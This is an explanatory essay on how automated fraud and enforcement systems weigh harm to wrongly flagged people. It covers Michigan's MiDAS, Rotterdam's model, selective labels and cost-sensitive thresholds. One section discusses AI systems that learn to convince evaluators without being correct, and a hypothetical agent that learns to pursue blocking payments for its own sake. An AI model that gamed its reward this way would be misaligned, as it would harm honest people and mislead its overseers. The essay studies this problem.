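# Keeping harm to flagged people on the cost side in automated enforcement

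## What automated enforcement decides, and where harm to flagged people enters the objective

Automated enforcement is the use of software to decide, or largely decide, whom an organisation suspects of breaking a rule and what it then does to them. Social media companies use it to take down posts and close accounts, banks to block payments, insurers to turn down claims, and governments to look for benefit fraud. The software flags a person, account, post, payment or claim as a suspected violation. The penalty is what then happens to the flagged person, which may be a removal, a block, a ban, a denial, a stopped benefit, a debt or a fine.

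Automated enforcement sometimes penalizes people who broke no rule. Between 2013 and 2015, the US state of Michigan used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse more than 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud without any human involvement. A later audit found that over 93 percent of the accusations it reviewed were wrong. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a legal study of welfare fraud algorithms, describes this case alongside Australia's Robodebt scheme and the childcare benefits scandal that led the Dutch government to resign in 2021.

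Whether operators have a reason to avoid this harm depends a good deal on the system's objective, which is the quantity that people build it, train it or pay its operator to increase. Harm to flagged people may lower that quantity, raise it or leave it unchanged.

### One claim, from score to report

Suppose a kitchen porter, Tom, loses half his shifts and claims £500 a month towards his rent. Software compares his claim with past claims and estimates a 7 percent probability of fraud, partly because he has moved house twice in a year. The agency has set the threshold for flagging at 5 percent, so the system flags Tom. A caseworker reviews the file and writes to ask for a tenancy agreement within fourteen days. The letter goes to Tom's old address, and when he doesn't reply, the caseworker stops the payments and demands back the £1,000 he has already received. Tom appeals, produces the agreement,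 and wins four months later. By then the agency's managers have read a quarterly report that lists his stopped payments as savings, and nobody corrects it.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses such a chain to screen requests for advances, repayable sums that cover the period before a person's first payment of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the tool, describes a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) trained on the outcomes of past requests to estimate the probability that a new one is fraudulent. Requests that score above a threshold go to staff, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. The employee who approves or declines a request does not see the score or know that the model sent it. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group to guard against reviewer bias. Claimants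 can appeal against a refusal.

In this case, the reporting went beyond managers to Parliament. Schofield (2025), DWP's most senior official, told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that staff had rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years and that the model had "directly saved" less than £5 million. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that when journalists asked whether that exceeds what the tool has cost, DWP did not say.

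In both the UK and Michigan, software picks out the people who must account for themselves, but how much more it decides is open to argument. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from October, the government denies using AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The advances model instead refers requests for a check before payment, which is administratively different, though perhaps less so for the person waiting. DWP is now testing another model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports the department's assurance that staff will make all the decisions. Michigan's system, MiDAS, did not require a staff decision. It posted a questionnaire to an online account that many claimants no longer opened, and ten days without a reply were enough for a finding of fraud.

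The same links appear in other systems. A moderation system scores a post, removes it above some threshold, and lets the user appeal. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that in the first two years of this European Union law on online platforms, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures and got about 30 percent of them overturned. A card issuer scores a purchase while the shopper stands at the till, and the review may be only a text message asking whether the purchase was genuine. An insurer's software checks a claim against the policy and past claims, and either sends doubtful claims to a reviewer or refuses them outright. The card issuer's report to managers shows fraud losses avoided, and the insurer's shows lower spending on claims.

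An error rate that is tolerable in one of these settings may be ruinous in another. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a study of how to spot harmful AI projects before anyone builds them, describes a company that took its fraud detection business from finance into unemployment benefits, child welfare and Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Moderate performance was good enough for the financial product, but public benefits required excellent performance. According to the study, the system was unlikely to reach that level with the data available.

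### Right flags, wrong flags and the base rate

An automated enforcement system either flags a person or lets them pass, and either decision can be wrong. A right flag falls on someone who broke the rule, and a wrong flag, or false positive, falls on someone who did not. If the system lets a rule-breaker pass, that is a missed violation, or false negative. Letting anyone else pass is a correct pass.

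Take 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1 percent are fraudulent. The system catches 90 percent of the fraud and flags 5 percent of the honest claims.

| | 1,000 fraudulent claims | 99,000 honest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 right flags | 4,950 wrong flags |
| Passed | 100 missed violations | 94,050 correct passes |

Recall is the share of violations that the system flags, here 90 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 900 out of 5,850, or about 15 percent. So more than five in six of the flagged people are honest, although the system catches nearly all the fraud and leaves 95 percent of honest claimants alone. The reason is the base rate, the share of violations among all cases. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, and a small slice of a very large group is bigger than a large slice of a small one. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f*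 the share of honest claims that the system flags, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With a base rate of 10 percent instead of 1, the same system would have a precision of 67 percent. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor guide here because, at the 1 percent base rate, the system is about 95 percent accurate, while one that never flagged anybody would be 99 percent accurate.

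Precision varies widely among real systems. A DWP algorithm for housing benefit wrongly flagged more than 200,000 claims as high risk, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 738*. Two-thirds of the claims it flagged were legitimate, a precision of about one third. Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025, quoted by Social Media Today, put precision above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content, but that number is less informative than precision to a person whose post has been removed. The content ran to hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1 percent of even one hundred billion is 100 million.

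People have to check which flags were right, and their judgments can be wrong. Meta's *Precision metric* describes people labelling samples of enforcement decisions, sometimes with two reviewers per case and a third to break ties, and notes that labellers make mistakes. Recall is harder to measure because someone has to look for missed cases among those the system let pass. DWP sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests for this purpose. The European Union now requires platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automatic removals, a rule that *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) examines.

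### Subtracted, absent, or counted as a gain

If each of those 100,000 claims is worth £500 and the agency denies every claim it flags, it withholds £2,925,000. Of this, £450,000 would have gone to fraudsters and £2,475,000 to honest people. The system's designers choose how the objective treats the £2,475,000 and the debts and distress that come with withholding it.

An objective may subtract the harm to flagged people, as when an agency scores its system on fraud prevented minus the losses of the honest claimants it cut off. The harm is then on the cost side, the part of an objective that counts against an action. An objective may instead leave the harm out, as when a platform judges its moderation software only by the share of forbidden posts it removes. Or it may count the harm as a gain, as when an agency records every stopped payment as a saving, whether or not the claimant was guilty.

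Whether an enforcer subtracts harm to flagged people from its objective or leaves it out can change how it enforces. In the economic model in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a social planner subtracts the harm that penalties do to honest applicants, while a firm that does not bear this harm ignores it. Both want the same amount of deterrence, but the firm gets it with severe penalties and little checking, while the planner checks more and penalises less.

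Omitting harm to flagged people from the objective also encourages wrong flags. If wrong flags carry no penalty, the surest way to catch all 1,000 fraudsters in the example is to flag all 100,000 claims, and only the cost of staff time stops the agency from doing so. An objective that counts harm as a gain has the same effect, so an outsider who saw only the number of flags might not be able to tell which objective the agency was using. The two objectives lead to different choices when the agency can deny only 1,000 claims. An agency that omits the harm still tries to find the fraudulent claims, while one that maximizes money withheld looks for the largest claims and prefers a large honest claim to a small fraudulent one.

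Actual organisations tend to be mixed cases, and DWP is one. Schofield's figure counts requests that staff rejected, including any they rejected by mistake. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same tool, reports a "true discovery rate" (precision) that treats a referral as correct once a member of staff has denied payment, so wrongly refusing an honest claimant raises the model's measured precision. DWP does monitor some of the harm, though. It measures the delay for flagged people whose requests staff approve (a median of one day), and it decided to retrain the model after finding, among other things, that the model referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, although staff refused the referred requests of both groups about equally often.

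An organisation can also want fewer wrong flags for its own reasons, because each one takes up a caseworker's time. Counting that time adds to the cost side of the system's objective, but the amount added is unrelated to what the claimant lost.

### Harm to the guilty

Correct flags also harm people. A fraudster who loses £500 is £500 worse off, though most people would say that is the intended result, since the money was not due and the loss may deter others. Someone who gives everyone's welfare equal weight would still count the fraudster's loss as a cost and look for a larger benefit to outweigh it, while someone who believes wrongdoers deserve punishment would count no cost, at least up to the deserved amount. On either view, a penalty can be too heavy. Michigan demanded up to four times the original benefit, plus interest, which would need justification even if every accusation had been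 true.

The line between guilty and innocent is unclear in benefit cases. Gilman defines welfare fraud as requiring an intentional misrepresentation or omission. She argues that before the pandemic, most of what was called fraud was honest error under complicated rules, or theft by insiders such as caseworkers. A claimant who misreads a form and draws £40 too much owes the £40 but has not committed fraud, so it would be right to flag the claim for overpayment and wrong to flag it for fraud. MiDAS did not distinguish between the two. Precision figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the flag refers to. Missed violations also do harm. Gilman cites an official estimate that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion from US unemployment insurance during the pandemic, and she attributes benefit fraud today largely to organised criminals.

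### Stated objective, training reward and learned goal

When people say that an enforcement system "wants" to cut people off, they could mean the organisation's stated aim, the number its engineers used in training, or the goal the model learned. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

The stated objective is the easiest to find. According to the answer to Parliament, the British government has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt work by the end of 2030–31. DWP's stated aims for the advances model include keeping the impact on legitimate claimants small.

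Training uses a narrower objective. It either raises a reward, which is the number a learning system receives for an action, or lowers a loss, which is a measure of error. According to DWP, the advances model learned to match the outcomes of past requests. DWP's description does not mention training on pounds saved, though a savings target could still affect the people who choose the threshold. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the "alignment problem" as the gap between what developers want and the stand-in they train on, and warns that a model can get better at earning its reward without getting better at the task.

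The learned goal is what the trained model actually pursues. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two ways this goal can differ from what the developers intended. In goal misspecification, the developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place instead.

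An AI agent that blocks payments could fail in either way. Its developers might reward every block, right or wrong. Or they might reward only blocks of real fraud, but train the agent where nearly every payment it could block was fraudulent, and it might learn to pursue blocking as such. An agent that had learned to stop fraud would behave the same way in training, and the two would differ only when handling honest customers' payments. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on a forum for AI safety research, makes the general point that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to very different results in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. Which motive to expect is disputed. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* contrasts a prediction that powerful models will pursue reward for its own sake with the view that reward only instils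 a set of context-dependent habits. The dispute matters for agents that can block, ban or deny by themselves, but it hardly arises for a plain classifier like DWP's, which outputs a probability and takes no action.

An organisation can also drift towards penalties without a learned goal, if its budget or fees grow with each one. The question is whether systems that people train or pay to enforce come to treat the penalty itself as success, and whether this happens through the labels, the reward, the goal a model learns from that reward, or financial incentives.

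## How a person comes to be labelled a fraud in the training data

Engineers train a fraud classifier on past claims or payments that somebody has already labelled as fraud or not fraud, and it learns which details tend to go with the fraud label. The label stands in for what the person actually did. If an agency has labelled honest people as frauds, the model learns to flag similar people, and flagging the honest people doesn't count as an error because the data records them as frauds.

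The label is often the finding of an investigator who has read the file and perhaps spoken to the claimant. This is usually the most careful judgment an agency has. But investigators see only the cases referred to them, and they may read a file differently when they know it looked suspicious.

Card companies rely heavily on chargebacks to label fraud. A cardholder tells her bank that she didn't make a purchase, the bank takes the money back from the shop, and the payment goes into the data as fraud. This label has the advantage of coming from someone outside the fraud team, but it is sometimes wrong. Some cardholders dispute purchases that they did make, because they have forgotten them or want the money back.

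A benefits agency can also record fraud when a claimant doesn't answer a letter, or when it mistakes an error on a form for a lie. The file of Tom, the kitchen porter whose letter went to his old address, may show a fraudulent claim until he wins his appeal. If engineers gather their training data during those four months, his case trains the next model to flag people who have moved house twice in a year. Michigan's unemployment agency treated both failures to reply and mistakes as fraud on a very large scale.

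### How MiDAS reached a finding of fraud

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, went live in October 2013. The agency also laid off hundreds of staff who had investigated fraud, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020). MiDAS followed fixed rules rather than learning from labels. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and described a set of logic trees whose rules the agency wrote and a contractor coded. MiDAS produced tens of thousands of official findings of fraud, in a form that a classifier could later learn from.

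The MiDAS software compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, going back six years, and opened a case when the two disagreed. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depend on weekly earnings, so MiDAS divided each quarter's wages by 13, which created some of the disagreements. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before his employer laid him off in early February. MiDAS spread that over the whole quarter, at $723.62 a week, and the agency accused him of working while he claimed benefits.

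Lawyers for the accused told Undark that when an employer and a worker disagreed about how a job had ended, the rules favoured the employer. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit. At a hearing in late 2019 the employer acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers, and a judge dismissed the case a few months later, nearly six years after the accusation. By then a county sheriff's office had turned Colvin down for a job because of the fraud charge and the debt. In other cases the agency already had the correct information. The magazine Government Technology describes Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had correctly told the agency that he quit his job. The agency accused him of fraud anyway, apparently because his report never reached MiDAS.

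Once a case was open, MiDAS sent its questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer used. Claimants had ten days to answer, or 14 if they used paper. If no answer came, the agency recorded that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled it. Some questionnaires were never sent, according to an earlier opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Claimants who phoned probably didn't get through, since Michigan's auditor general found that about 90 percent of more than 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered.

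Failing to answer an agency's letter is evidence of fraud only if fraudsters ignore letters more often than honest people do. An agency that writes to people about benefits they stopped drawing years ago should expect many honest people not to reply.

Claimants who answered were not much safer, because certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even when the claimant indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they saw it as "too punitive on the claimant". It also suggested removing answers that led to innocent findings, such as the option of explaining that an overpayment came from a mistake. The staff had been treating harm to the claimant as a reason for caution, and the consultants saw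 this as a fault to correct. CSG also wanted an examiner to review the software's recommendations and the form to give claimants more information about the accusation. The agency left that information off its new form and, in most cases, had no examiner review the recommendations.

Claimants automatically owed a penalty of two or four times the overpayment, depending on whether it reached $500, on top of repayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, who did not answer her questionnaire, received a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. She later admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS issued payment demands and intercepted tax refunds, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages. An accusation that nobody appealed became final. In the case study *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl,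 a law professor who represented some of the accused, writes that the agency considers such a finding final even if the claimant never received it, so nobody can hear the merits.

A person might also admit fraud to reduce the debt. Another plaintiff in Cahoo's case, whose questionnaires had gone to an address she had left, faced a bill of $32,748. She said she had misreported her wages by mistake. During her bankruptcy in 2017, she signed a consent judgment admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70. An engineer reading her file would see the admission but couldn't tell whether she had lied to the agency or had settled to escape the larger debt.

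### What the state found when it looked again

*How algorithms intended to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor* (Gilman, 2020) puts the number of accusations at roughly 48,000, five times as many as under the previous system. The state's final count, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017), was 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one case. Reviewers went through 62,784 cases in which the accused had not appealed. They reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 cases that MiDAS had decided alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that MiDAS had opened and then passed to an investigator. In total, they reversed about 44,000 cases, or 70 percent.

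The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier stage of the review, when officials had examined 22,427 of the computer-only findings and overturned 20,965 (Associated Press, 2017). A federal appeals court later attributed that review to Michigan's Auditor General, but the agency had reviewed its own cases at the request of a member of Congress.

According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not due but had not intended fraud. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report on the cases with some staff involvement, however, attributes 72 percent of 6,872 reversals to the averaging of quarterly wages. Reviewers dropped those accusations unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do, so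 a few of the people they cleared may have been working. The review therefore can't establish how many of the accused were honest, but it does establish that the agency had called tens of thousands of people frauds without the evidence to support it.

For training data, the 44 percent is perhaps more troubling than the 93, because engineers would normally trust a case that an investigator had handled. In Michigan, staff who made findings used the same logic trees as the software. It is also unclear which findings staff made. An agency witness attributed one plaintiff's findings to an examiner, but the system had logged them as automatic, with status changes seconds apart and well outside office hours. A record of successful appeals would not have revealed the problem either, because appeals had settled only 4,955 cases, about one in fourteen. An engineer who kept every finding that no judge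 had overturned would have kept nearly all the bad ones.

The agency switched off automatic findings in August 2015. According to the District Court's later opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, its director said that staff had warned her the system was finding fraud too often. A month later the US Department of Labor told her that a finding of fraud needed a complete investigation and that an automated system could not make one. She replied that her staff could find no such limit in the regulations. In 2017 the state announced a settlement that formalized the reforms (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*).

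The courts then split over who was liable for the damage. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of seven Michigan Supreme Court justices held that claimants could sue the state for money damages if it had taken their property without due process. Grant Bauserman had been eligible for his benefits and had protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund before it declared its own findings void. The case settled for $20 million, with final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023, published by FindLaw), a federal appeals court gave two agency supervisors immunity without deciding whether the questionnaires and notices were lawful. The court pointed out that the four remaining plaintiffs had received some notice and could appeal at several levels before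 the state took any money.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Michigan eventually reviewed its old cases. Most enforcers don't, and some decisions leave no outcome to check. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, a paper about bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would turn up for trial only if the judge releases him. The missing outcomes are hard to guess because judges notice things that nobody writes down, such as how a defendant behaves in court, so the defendants they jail may differ from those they release even when the files look the same.

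An approved payment may later bring a chargeback, but a blocked payment can't. If the blocked customer was honest, she uses another card or gives up, and nothing in the chargeback data shows that the block was wrong. A bank that tests its model only on approved payments will see much of the fraud it let through but none of the honest customers it blocked. It could instead add blocked payments to the data as frauds (eBay has used blocked payments in training), but then it would count every wrong block as correct.

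A benefits agency investigates the people it flags and pays the rest, so it seldom learns about fraud among the people it doesn't flag. It does get a finding on each person it flags. These findings should expose wrong flags, but only if they are based on something other than the flag and its consequences, which MiDAS findings often were not.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial way round the problem, called contraction. It applies where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and some judges are much more lenient than others. A researcher takes the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, whose outcomes the court knows, and has an algorithm choose which of them to jail until it is as strict as some other judge. The researcher can then compare how many of the people the algorithm and that judge would each release fail to appear in court. The method depends on having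 a lenient judge. One program with one threshold has no equivalent, so an enforcer would have to create the leniency by letting some flagged cases through.

### How a system confirms its own flags

Suppose an agency retrains a model on findings that its own penalties produced. The first model flags 100 claims, of which 15 are fraudulent and 85 honest. The agency writes to all 100 people and records anyone who doesn't reply as a fraud. Of the honest claimants, 60 have recently moved house and never see the letter, while the other 25 reply and clear themselves. The agency correctly identifies all 15 fraudsters, whether they reply or not, so its records show 75 frauds among the 100 flagged claims.

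Engineers train a second model on those records. Most of the "frauds" had recently moved and none of the cleared claimants had, so the model learns to flag recent movers. It flags 100 new claims, all from recent movers, and 10 of them are fraudulent. Nine in ten of the honest claimants miss the letter.

| | First model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 15 | 10 |
| Honest claimants who miss the letter, recorded as frauds | 60 | 81 |
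| Honest claimants who reply and clear themselves | 25 | 9 |
| Precision according to the agency's records | 75% | 91% |
| True precision | 15% | 10% |

The retrained model catches less fraud and harms more honest people, but it looks like a clear improvement in the agency's own records. It has become good at predicting who will miss a letter. Recall looks even better, at 100 percent for both models, if the agency assumes that everyone it passed was honest, because its records then contain no missed violations.

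The example is extreme in that real agencies rarely rely on silence alone. The same thing can happen to a lesser degree wherever the penalty affects the evidence. A claimant whose payments have stopped may lose her phone or her home, and miss the appointment where she could have explained herself. A person with an earlier fraud finding looks riskier the next time, even if the finding was wrong. DWP's measure of precision would hide any wrong refusals by staff in much the same way.

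### Rotterdam's investigated thousands

The Dutch city of Rotterdam trained a welfare fraud model on the results of its past investigations and used it from 2017 to 2021. The model gave each of about 30,000 people on welfare a risk score, which the city used to choose whom to investigate. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data, and published their findings in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The data covered 12,707 people the city had investigated and labelled each person with the outcome. The model used 315 details about each person, including age, sex, command of Dutch and some of the impressions caseworkers had noted.

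In the journalists' tests, being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score, so a young single mother who had recently immigrated would tend to rank high on the city's list. Rotterdam's Court of Audit had already warned in 2021 that inputs such as language could lead to biased results, and the city stopped using the model that year.

High scores for single mothers do not show that the labels were wrong. Single mothers may have broken the rules more often, since rules about who lives in a household are easy for them to break by accident, or investigators may have looked harder at them. Either would produce the same pattern in the findings, so a model trained on those findings cannot be used to distinguish the two.

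### Labels that do not depend on suspicion

An agency could fairly argue that it has no better way to label old cases than to rely on its investigators' judgments. An investigator who has read the file and questioned the claimant usually knows more about the case than anyone else. Random checks are also a slow way to collect examples. If 1 percent of claims are fraudulent, investigating 1,000 claims at random would find about ten frauds and subject about 990 honest people to an investigation. Ten examples are far too few to train most models, while investigating 1,000 suspicious claims might yield hundreds.

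This is a good argument for training on investigators' findings, but not for trusting them unchecked. Checking takes far fewer cases than training. Suppose the first model in the table had flagged thousands of claims in the same proportions. An auditor who picked 100 of them at random and properly established the facts of each would find about 15 frauds, give or take 7, where the agency had recorded 75. To learn about missed fraud as well, she would have to sample from all claims, flagged or not. In either case she should not know the model's score, and she has to reach the claimant, because random selection won't help if she counts an unanswered letter as fraud.

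The United States already does something like this for unemployment insurance. Under the Labor Department's Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme, state staff investigate random samples of payments, and their results determine the official rate of improper payments. Gilman gives that rate as 10.6 percent for 2019, including payments of the wrong amount, and notes that estimates of intentional fraud are much lower. The audits cover claimants whether or not anyone suspected them, so when fraud findings rose fivefold under MiDAS, officials could have checked whether the audits showed a similar rise in fraud.

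## The price of a wrong flag and the threshold it sets

Even a model trained on sound labels gives only a probability, so the operator has to choose the threshold. Tom's agency chose 5 percent. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and can be calculated with a standard formula.

### Deriving the threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the rule that later work on fraud detection often cites. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, a wrong flag costs C_FP and a missed violation costs C_FN (the letters stand for false positive and false negative). Take a case with probability *p* of being a violation. A flag on it would be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Letting it pass has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

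(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It is 50 percent if the two mistakes cost the same, and 10 percent if a missed violation costs nine times as much as a wrong flag. Elkan notes that standard learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy and so implicitly use 50 percent. An engineer who uses them without considering costs therefore treats the two mistakes as equally costly.

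Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the formula also works backwards. A 5 percent threshold makes sense if a missed fraud is 19 times as bad as a wrong flag, whether or not anyone at Tom's agency ever put it that way. (The same trick works on the rewards that developers publish for fraud-blocking models.)

In practice, correct decisions have costs too, since a caseworker spends as long on a right flag as on a wrong one. The formula still holds if C_FP means the extra cost of flagging an innocent person compared with letting them pass, and C_FN means the extra cost of passing a violation compared with catching it. Elkan adds that costs need not be money, and gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples. An operator can therefore include the flagged person's suffering in C_FP, but the formula works equally well without it.

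### One example worked three ways

Suppose that stopping a fraudulent claim saves an agency £800 and that each flag costs £50 in caseworker time. Stopping an honest claim does £2,000 of harm to the claimant, who falls behind with the rent and borrows to eat. For simplicity, assume the caseworker never catches a mistake, so every flag ends in a stopped claim.

If the agency counts the harm, a wrong flag costs £2,050. A missed fraud costs £750, because the agency loses £800 but saves the £50 review. The threshold is 2,050 / 2,800, or 73 percent.

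If the agency leaves out the harm, a wrong flag costs only the £50 review, and the threshold drops to 50 / 800, or 6.25 percent.

Now suppose the agency books every stopped payment as £800 saved, whether or not the person is guilty. Every flag, right or wrong, then brings in £750 after the cost of the review, so the agency does best on paper by flagging everyone. The formula gives no threshold, because C_FP is −750, C_FN is 750 and the denominator is zero. Elkan's "reasonableness" conditions cover this situation by requiring each mistake to cost more than the corresponding correct decision. If a wrong flag costs no more than a correct pass, but a missed violation still costs more than a right flag, the optimal policy is to flag every case.

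Tom has a 7 percent probability of fraud. Flagging him is worth −£1,854 to the agency that counts the harm, £6 to the agency that leaves it out, and £750 to the agency that books every stop as a saving.

The effect on a whole caseload is easier to see in a table. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent. A model estimates the probability of fraud at 80 percent for 500 claims, 15 percent for 2,000 and about 0.3 percent for the other 97,500, and these estimates match the actual fraud rate in each group.

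| | Harm counted | Harm left out | Every stop booked as a saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 73% | 6.25% | none |
| Claims flagged | 500 | 2,500 | 100,000 |
| Frauds stopped | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims stopped | 100 | 1,800 | 99,000 |
| Result in the agency's own books | £95,000 | £435,000 | £75,000,000 |
| Fraud prevented, minus reviews and harm | £95,000 | −£3,165,000 | −£202,200,000 |

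All three agencies use the same model, so an auditor who tested only its predictions would find no difference between them. An agency that leaves out harm to flagged people when it sets its threshold stops 300 more frauds, but also 1,700 more honest claims.

Courts, politicians and staff shortages would keep any real agency from stopping every claim. But the incentive to do so would remain even if the agency later struck nine in ten of the false savings from its books. A wrong stop would still bring in £80 on average and the review would cost £50, so stopping an obviously honest claim would still pay. The incentive disappears only when fewer than one in sixteen wrong stops stay on the books as savings.

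The agency's accountants are right that it kept the £800, but wrong to count this as a gain, because the agency owed that money.

The £2,000 is a guess, and any money value for personal harm is open to argument. But the threshold is most sensitive to the first few hundred pounds of harm. Harm of £700 brings it to 50 percent, while doubling the harm from £2,000 to £4,000 raises it only from 73 to 84 percent. An agency will therefore treat most claims the same way whether it uses £2,000 or £4,000, but very differently if it uses zero.

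### The enforcer's loss and the person's loss

Besides a reviewer's time, a wrong flag can cost the enforcer a sale or a customer. These losses belong in C_FP, but most of the published card-fraud work cited here prices only the enforcer's losses and leaves out the flagged person's.

The simplest scheme appears in *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015), which used 236,735 transactions from a European card processor. A missed fraud costs the amount of the transaction, while a flag costs the staff time needed to investigate it, whether or not the flag is correct. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) prices bank transfers the same way, though it suggests the cost of a wrong flag could instead vary with the friction the cardholder experiences. Under this scheme, the system flags a payment whenever the probability of fraud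 times the amount exceeds the cost of the check. If a check costs €5, the system flags a €1,000 transfer once the probability of fraud passes half a percent, a threshold at which 199 out of 200 customers are honest. This is quite reasonable if the flag leads to a short phone call, but much less so if the bank freezes the account of someone who is abroad and has no other card.

*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) counts lost business instead. It assumes that half of wrongly blocked purchases never go through on the card, and that the bank loses its 1.75 percent interchange fee on each of those. A wrong block on a €100 purchase therefore costs the bank about 88 cents on average, against €100 for a missed fraud, which puts the threshold just under 1 percent. The same paper cites a 2015 industry estimate of $118 billion in wrongly blocked sales, compared with $9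 billion in actual card fraud. The shop loses the whole sale while the bank loses only its fee, so even two firms handling the same purchase would set very different thresholds.

Some authors try to price the customer's annoyance, and Elkan's credit card example puts it at $20. With the other figures in that example, it would pay to refuse a $1,000 purchase once the probability of fraud reaches just under 4 percent.

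Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. They warn against simply multiplying price by risk, because the system would then investigate almost every expensive order and delay honest customers. In their formula, a wrong flag costs Amazon the investigation, the profit on the sale and "friction", which they define as the fall in the customer's lifetime value to the company, or the price of a coupon to make up for the trouble. For a $500 pair of shoes with a 10 percent profit margin, if an investigation costs $5 and friction $20, Amazon should investigate when the probability of fraud exceeds 14 percent, compared with 11 percent if it ignored friction.

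The customer's annoyance matters in this formula to the extent that it reduces Amazon's future profits. That works reasonably well for shoes, because an annoyed customer can shop elsewhere and the company loses the sales. But a benefit claimant can't take her claim to another government. When people depend more on the enforcer, bad treatment harms them more but loses the enforcer less business, so a price based on lost business is likely to be lowest where the harm is greatest.

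A wrong flag on a bank account application falls somewhere in between. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for research on how models and human reviewers can share fraud decisions, notes that such a flag can significantly affect a person's life, because they may be unable to open an account or get credit, while the bank loses the profit on one customer. *FiFAR* also warns that models trained on its data tend to raise more false alarms about people aged 50 or over, so the harm the bank doesn't count would fall more heavily on them.

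Teaching material is also written from the enforcer's point of view. A well-known set of German loan records comes with a table of costs in which lending to a bad customer costs 5 and refusing a good one costs 1. Elkan criticises the table because a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever applied, so refusing a good customer and refusing a bad one should have the same cost. That holds for the bank's cash but not for the applicants, since only the good customer has lost a loan they would have repaid.

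scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for a widely used software library, takes the same 5 to 1 ratio and explains it by what is less costly for the lender. It also gives the resulting threshold as 1/5, although Elkan's formula gives 1/6. When the software searched for the cheapest threshold directly, it settled on 2 percent. The formula is reliable only when the model's probabilities are, which is one reason why engineers often search for a threshold instead of calculating it.

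Bad labels cause the same problem on a larger scale. The retrained model in the unanswered-letters example had a precision of 91 percent according to the agency's records, but its actual precision was 10 percent. If its scores matched those records, its flags would clear even the 73 percent threshold, and the agency would stop nine honest claims for every fraud while believing it had accounted for the harm.

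### How money-laundering models weigh the two errors

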